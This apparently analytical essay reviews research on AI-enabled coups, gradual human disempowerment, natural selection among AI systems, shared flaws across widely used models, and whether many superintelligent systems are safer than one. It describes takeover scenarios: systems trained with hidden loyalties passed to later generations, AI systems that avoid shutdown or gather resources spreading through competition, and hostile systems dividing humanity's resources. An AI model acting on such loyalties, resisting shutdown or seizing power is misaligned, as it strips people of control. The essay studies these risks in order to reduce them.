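A small group that wants to seize a country has always needed many people to carry out its orders and many more to stand aside. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle, because obedient AI systems could replace the officials and soldiers who carry out the orders. A head of state might demand military AI that obeys only him. The chief executive of an AI company might secretly make systems loyal to himself that the army later buys. If AI then did most of the work of building new AI, each generation could pass the hidden loyalty to the next. A few insiders might also keep the best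 models for themselves and use them to plan a coup and hack anyone likely to resist.

Suppose a plot needs 20 commanders to obey, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing. All 20 will obey only about 12 percent of the time. If 20 copies of one AI model replace them, with the same 10 percent chance of refusing, and the copies always decide alike, all 20 will obey 90 percent of the time. But if the developer trained the model well enough that it had a 95 percent chance of refusing, all 20 copies would probably refuse together.

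One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would also make it very easy for AI with goals of its own to take power. The plotters would have to trust the AI to seize the country, and they couldn't easily use people to control it. This danger might deter a careful plotter, but people who stage coups already accept enormous risks.

### Can open models protect citizens?

Open models would help citizens most before a coup. Journalists and opposition parties could use them to search government contracts for signs that a leader was building a private force, and legislators could get technical advice from outside the ministry they were meant to supervise. If open models are only months behind the best closed model, plotters with exclusive access to that model also have less of an advantage.

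After a coup, access to a model would help much less, because a protest organiser with a laptop can't stop armed drones.

Open weights could make a coup easier. When the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over surveillance and autonomous weapons, Anthropic could at least object to how the Pentagon used its model. A government that runs an open model has no supplier to object, and it can keep training the model until it stops refusing orders.

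Open models probably offset only a small part of this danger. Who controls the AI inside the army and the civil service matters more, as does whether courts and legislators can inspect it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties within each country. Ten countries with equal numbers of chips would meet only the first part of this recommendation if a single ministry ran all the chips in each.

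### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose control gradually, without anyone trying to take it. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes a scenario in which software recommends business decisions so well that managers let it do nearly all of their work. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so most automate. The automated companies then trade mainly with one another, in materials, construction and robots, until they form a "production web" that can operate without outside companies. The automated companies' human workers leave with generous retirement packages.

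For a while, people get plenty of cheap goods. This makes the companies hard to challenge under competition law, because courts look for harm to consumers. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies still serve humanity or merely appease it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

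Critch tells the story several ways. In one version, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies are doing. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries must do the same or lose importance. Every version ends the same way, because competition keeps rewarding whoever automates most. Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. So shutting down one company, or making its AI safer, would not be enough to change the outcome.

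In this story, the division of power is part of the problem. A singleton could order every company to slow down, but each of five rival powers would have to worry that the other four would not slow down.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, try to explain why people would lose influence even if every AI system did what its owner asked. People steer the economy and the state deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but they also have influence because governments and companies need their work. About 60 percent of American output goes to workers, and consumers, who mostly live on wages, buy about 70 percent of that output. If AI did nearly all the work, strikes would achieve nothing and most people would have much less to spend. Wages might rise at first and collapse only as automation neared completion, so the early years could look reassuring.

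A government in such an economy would get most of its revenue from AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to a rentier state, which lives on income from oil or similar sources and can buy the loyalty of its army and elite without taxing ordinary people. Citizens also had bargaining power when rulers needed them as soldiers in mass armies, and automated forces would remove it.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison, but claims that most people in Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela live in abject poverty. That is wrong about the first two, whose governments have used oil money to give many citizens a comfortable life while allowing them little political say. Norway gives more reason for hope, since it earns a great deal from oil and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. But it was a democracy before it found the oil,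 and its government still depends on its citizens' work. Countries may therefore do much better if they settle who controls the income from AI before most of it arrives.

Culture could change in a similar way. Ideologies that ruined the communities holding them have tended to disappear with those communities. If AI systems produced and spread most ideas, an ideology that was terrible for people could still survive.

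Human influence may begin to decline long before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will first compete with teams of people and AI assistants. These teams could drive out people who work without AI by working faster, even if their work reflects their members' values less well.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food and energy because AI companies outbid them for land and power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people also lose every realistic way to regain their influence. Depending heavily on AI does not by itself meet that condition. People depend on electricity, for example, but can still regulate the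 power companies.

### Selection among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that competition will shape the AI systems themselves. Natural selection occurs when things vary, pass on their traits, and spread at different rates because of those traits. AI models vary, developers build new versions from successful ones, and models that help their users win customers or battles spread. This process doesn't require any system to intend to spread. If models that bend rules, gather resources or avoid being shut down help their users win, these traits will become more common in later generations.

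A small difference in growth rates can have a large effect over time. Suppose half of all capital starts in companies that keep people in charge of important decisions, and half in companies that do not. The supervised companies grow by 5 percent a year and the others by 8 percent. After fifty years, the supervised companies are more than eleven times as large, but their share of capital has fallen from 50 percent to about 20. People would have lost relative power even though society had become much wealthier.

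But when humans do the selecting, they can produce obedient AI as well as selfish AI. Breeders turned wolves into dogs by keeping the animals that suited them, and AI developers likewise decide which models to copy. Hendrycks's argument holds only if competition is so strong that developers who choose safer but slower models are soon replaced by those who don't.

### Can owners, laws and consumers still steer?

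One objection to Critch's story is that competition makes companies produce efficiently but does not determine who benefits. An automated company could use the best available machines, trade with other automated companies and still pay its profits to its shareholders, who could spend them on schools or holidays. If farmland and water were running out, a company that served its owners would try to protect those resources. Critch needs to explain why the AI managers stop doing what their owners want.

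Keeping them loyal may also cost little. If supervision lowered growth from 8 percent to 7.9, the supervised companies would still have about 49 percent of the capital after fifty years.

A defender of the story can answer that the boards themselves give up control. A board that reviews important decisions every week may find that its rivals decide in minutes. It then tells its AI manager to stop asking for approval, even though it knows some decisions will turn out worse. The boards might all prefer to slow down together, but competition law makes it difficult for rivals to agree to this. How much this harms the owners depends on how often the AI's unsupervised decisions differ from what the owners would have wanted, which nobody knows yet.

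*How to Count AIs* (2026) considers companies that AI systems would run for human owners. An owner would not normally let the AI spend company money on its own goals, but if the company was doing well, the owner might rationally pay the AI a kind of salary by letting it use some of the assets as it liked. AI systems could thus come to control more of the economy with their owners' consent. Ownership also protects only people who own something, so everyone else would have to rely on the law.

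If a law requires every company in a country to keep a person in charge of certain decisions, none of them falls behind its domestic rivals by doing so. Governments can also tax AI and share the proceeds. *Position* urges them to pass such taxes early, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution may only move the problem, because people who live on government payments depend on the government more than it depends on them. Consumers could still boycott companies they disliked, but boycotts would have less effect as consumers' share of spending fell.

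Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that makes matters worse but not feedback that could stop the decline. For example, people who expect to lose their jobs or their say in politics are likely to organise, strike and vote for parties that promise to resist. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval before such AI arrives. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through.

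The history of nuclear power gives him some support. Public opposition helped end it in Germany, which closed its last reactors in 2023 although they still worked. But France kept its reactors and China built many more. If AI gave a much greater military advantage than reactors do, a country that refused to use it would take a far bigger risk than Germany did.

The case for gradual disempowerment therefore seems weaker for companies under one effective government than for rival states. A government can make all its companies slow down together, whereas rival states would need an agreement and a way to check that the others were keeping it.

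### Thousands of holders, a handful of models

Even if many people hold AI, most may use the same few models. A small fraction of public models accounts for nearly all downloads, and many of the others are modified copies of popular ones. Suppose 1,000 holders use three models, with 50 percent on the first, 30 percent on the second and 20 percent on the third. Applying the measure that converted Europe's unequal states into an equivalent number of equal ones gives about 2.6 equally used models.

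Suppose any model has a 1 percent chance of containing a disastrous flaw. If 1,000 holders each used an independently built model, about ten would have a flawed one, and the other 990 could help them. If all 1,000 used the same model, the average number affected would still be ten, but there would be a 99 percent chance that no holder was affected and a 1 percent chance that all of them were, with nobody left to help.

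Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* points out that shared failures are also hard to notice, because they look like agreement. If five independent reviewers each miss an error 10 percent of the time, all five will miss it once in 100,000 cases. Five copies of one model with the same blind spot will all miss it 10 percent of the time, and the person in charge will see five confident approvals.

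Holders that use the same model may share its values as well as its flaws. If a developer trained a political slant into a popular model, ministries and newspapers in dozens of countries might receive slanted advice without noticing. Advisers to two hostile governments could misread a crisis in the same way because they used the same model. Copies of a model working for rival owners might even cooperate with each other more easily than their owners would like.

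A large advantage of sharing a model is that when one holder finds a flaw, all the others can learn of it, though each must then replace its own copy. Modified versions may behave differently enough to avoid some shared flaws, but holders shouldn't rely on this without testing. Wide access would keep power more securely divided if holders used models from several developers with different data and methods.

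### Are many AI systems safer than one?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that people would be safer with many superintelligent AI systems than with one. They suppose that each new system has a 10 percent chance of being aligned with humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10 percent chance that the surviving system is aligned. If many survive, about a tenth of them should be aligned.

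How much this helps depends on how many allies humanity needs. The table shows the chance of having enough, assuming that the systems are equally powerful and that whether each one is aligned is independent of whether the others are.

| Share of systems that must be aligned | One system | Ten systems | A hundred systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5% | 10% | 65% | 98% |
| At least 10% | 10% | 65% | 55% |
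| At least 20% | 10% | 26% | 0.2% |
| At least 30% | 10% | 7% | Almost 0% |

A hundred AI systems are far safer than one if humanity needs only a few of them on its side. But if it needs a fifth of them, failure is almost certain with a hundred systems, while a single system still offers a one-in-ten chance of success.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a few allies could be enough to preserve human influence, because small states often gain influence by joining coalitions. Ordeshook and colleagues' reasoning implies that this depends on how the rest of the power is divided. If two hostile groups of AI systems each have 45 percent of the power and humanity's allies have 10 percent, either group needs the allies for a majority. If the hostile groups have 60 and 30 percent, the larger group already has a majority, so the allies' support makes no difference.

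The systems may also not be independent. If developers all use the same training method, or build on the same open model, the systems could all turn out aligned or all hostile. A hundred systems would then carry the same risk as one. More variety would avoid this, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that it could also make different systems harder to align by the same method.

Selection could also shrink humanity's 10 percent share, because the extra constraints on aligned systems may make them slightly less capable. If aligned systems grew at 5 percent a year and other systems at 8 percent, that share would fall to less than 3 percent in fifty years.

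The systems might also fight. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that a long war between AI systems could kill people as bystanders, even if many of the systems were friendly. They also accept that a single gamble could be safer if lasting conflict is likely enough. Suppose a world with many systems starts out safe but has a 2 percent chance each year of a war that destroys humanity. After about 114 years, humanity's chance of having survived falls below 10 percent. A single aligned system that kept the peace forever would then have been safer. If the yearly risk fell quickly, having many systems could remain safer indefinitely.

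Peace between the systems could be just as bad for people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that deals would make it more likely that several systems survive. But suppose two hostile systems each control 40 percent of the world's resources and people control the other 20. The systems could avoid a destructive war with each other and each gain another 10 percent by dividing what people have, much as Poland's neighbours divided Poland.

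More AI projects make a single winner less likely, but they also make it harder for humanity to decide against building power-seeking AI, or to find and disable such systems in time. Open release has the same drawback because it lets more groups start projects. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore do not simply recommend more projects. They are more confident about automatic tools that find and fix software flaws, which would help protect people from a hostile AI whether or not it had rivals.
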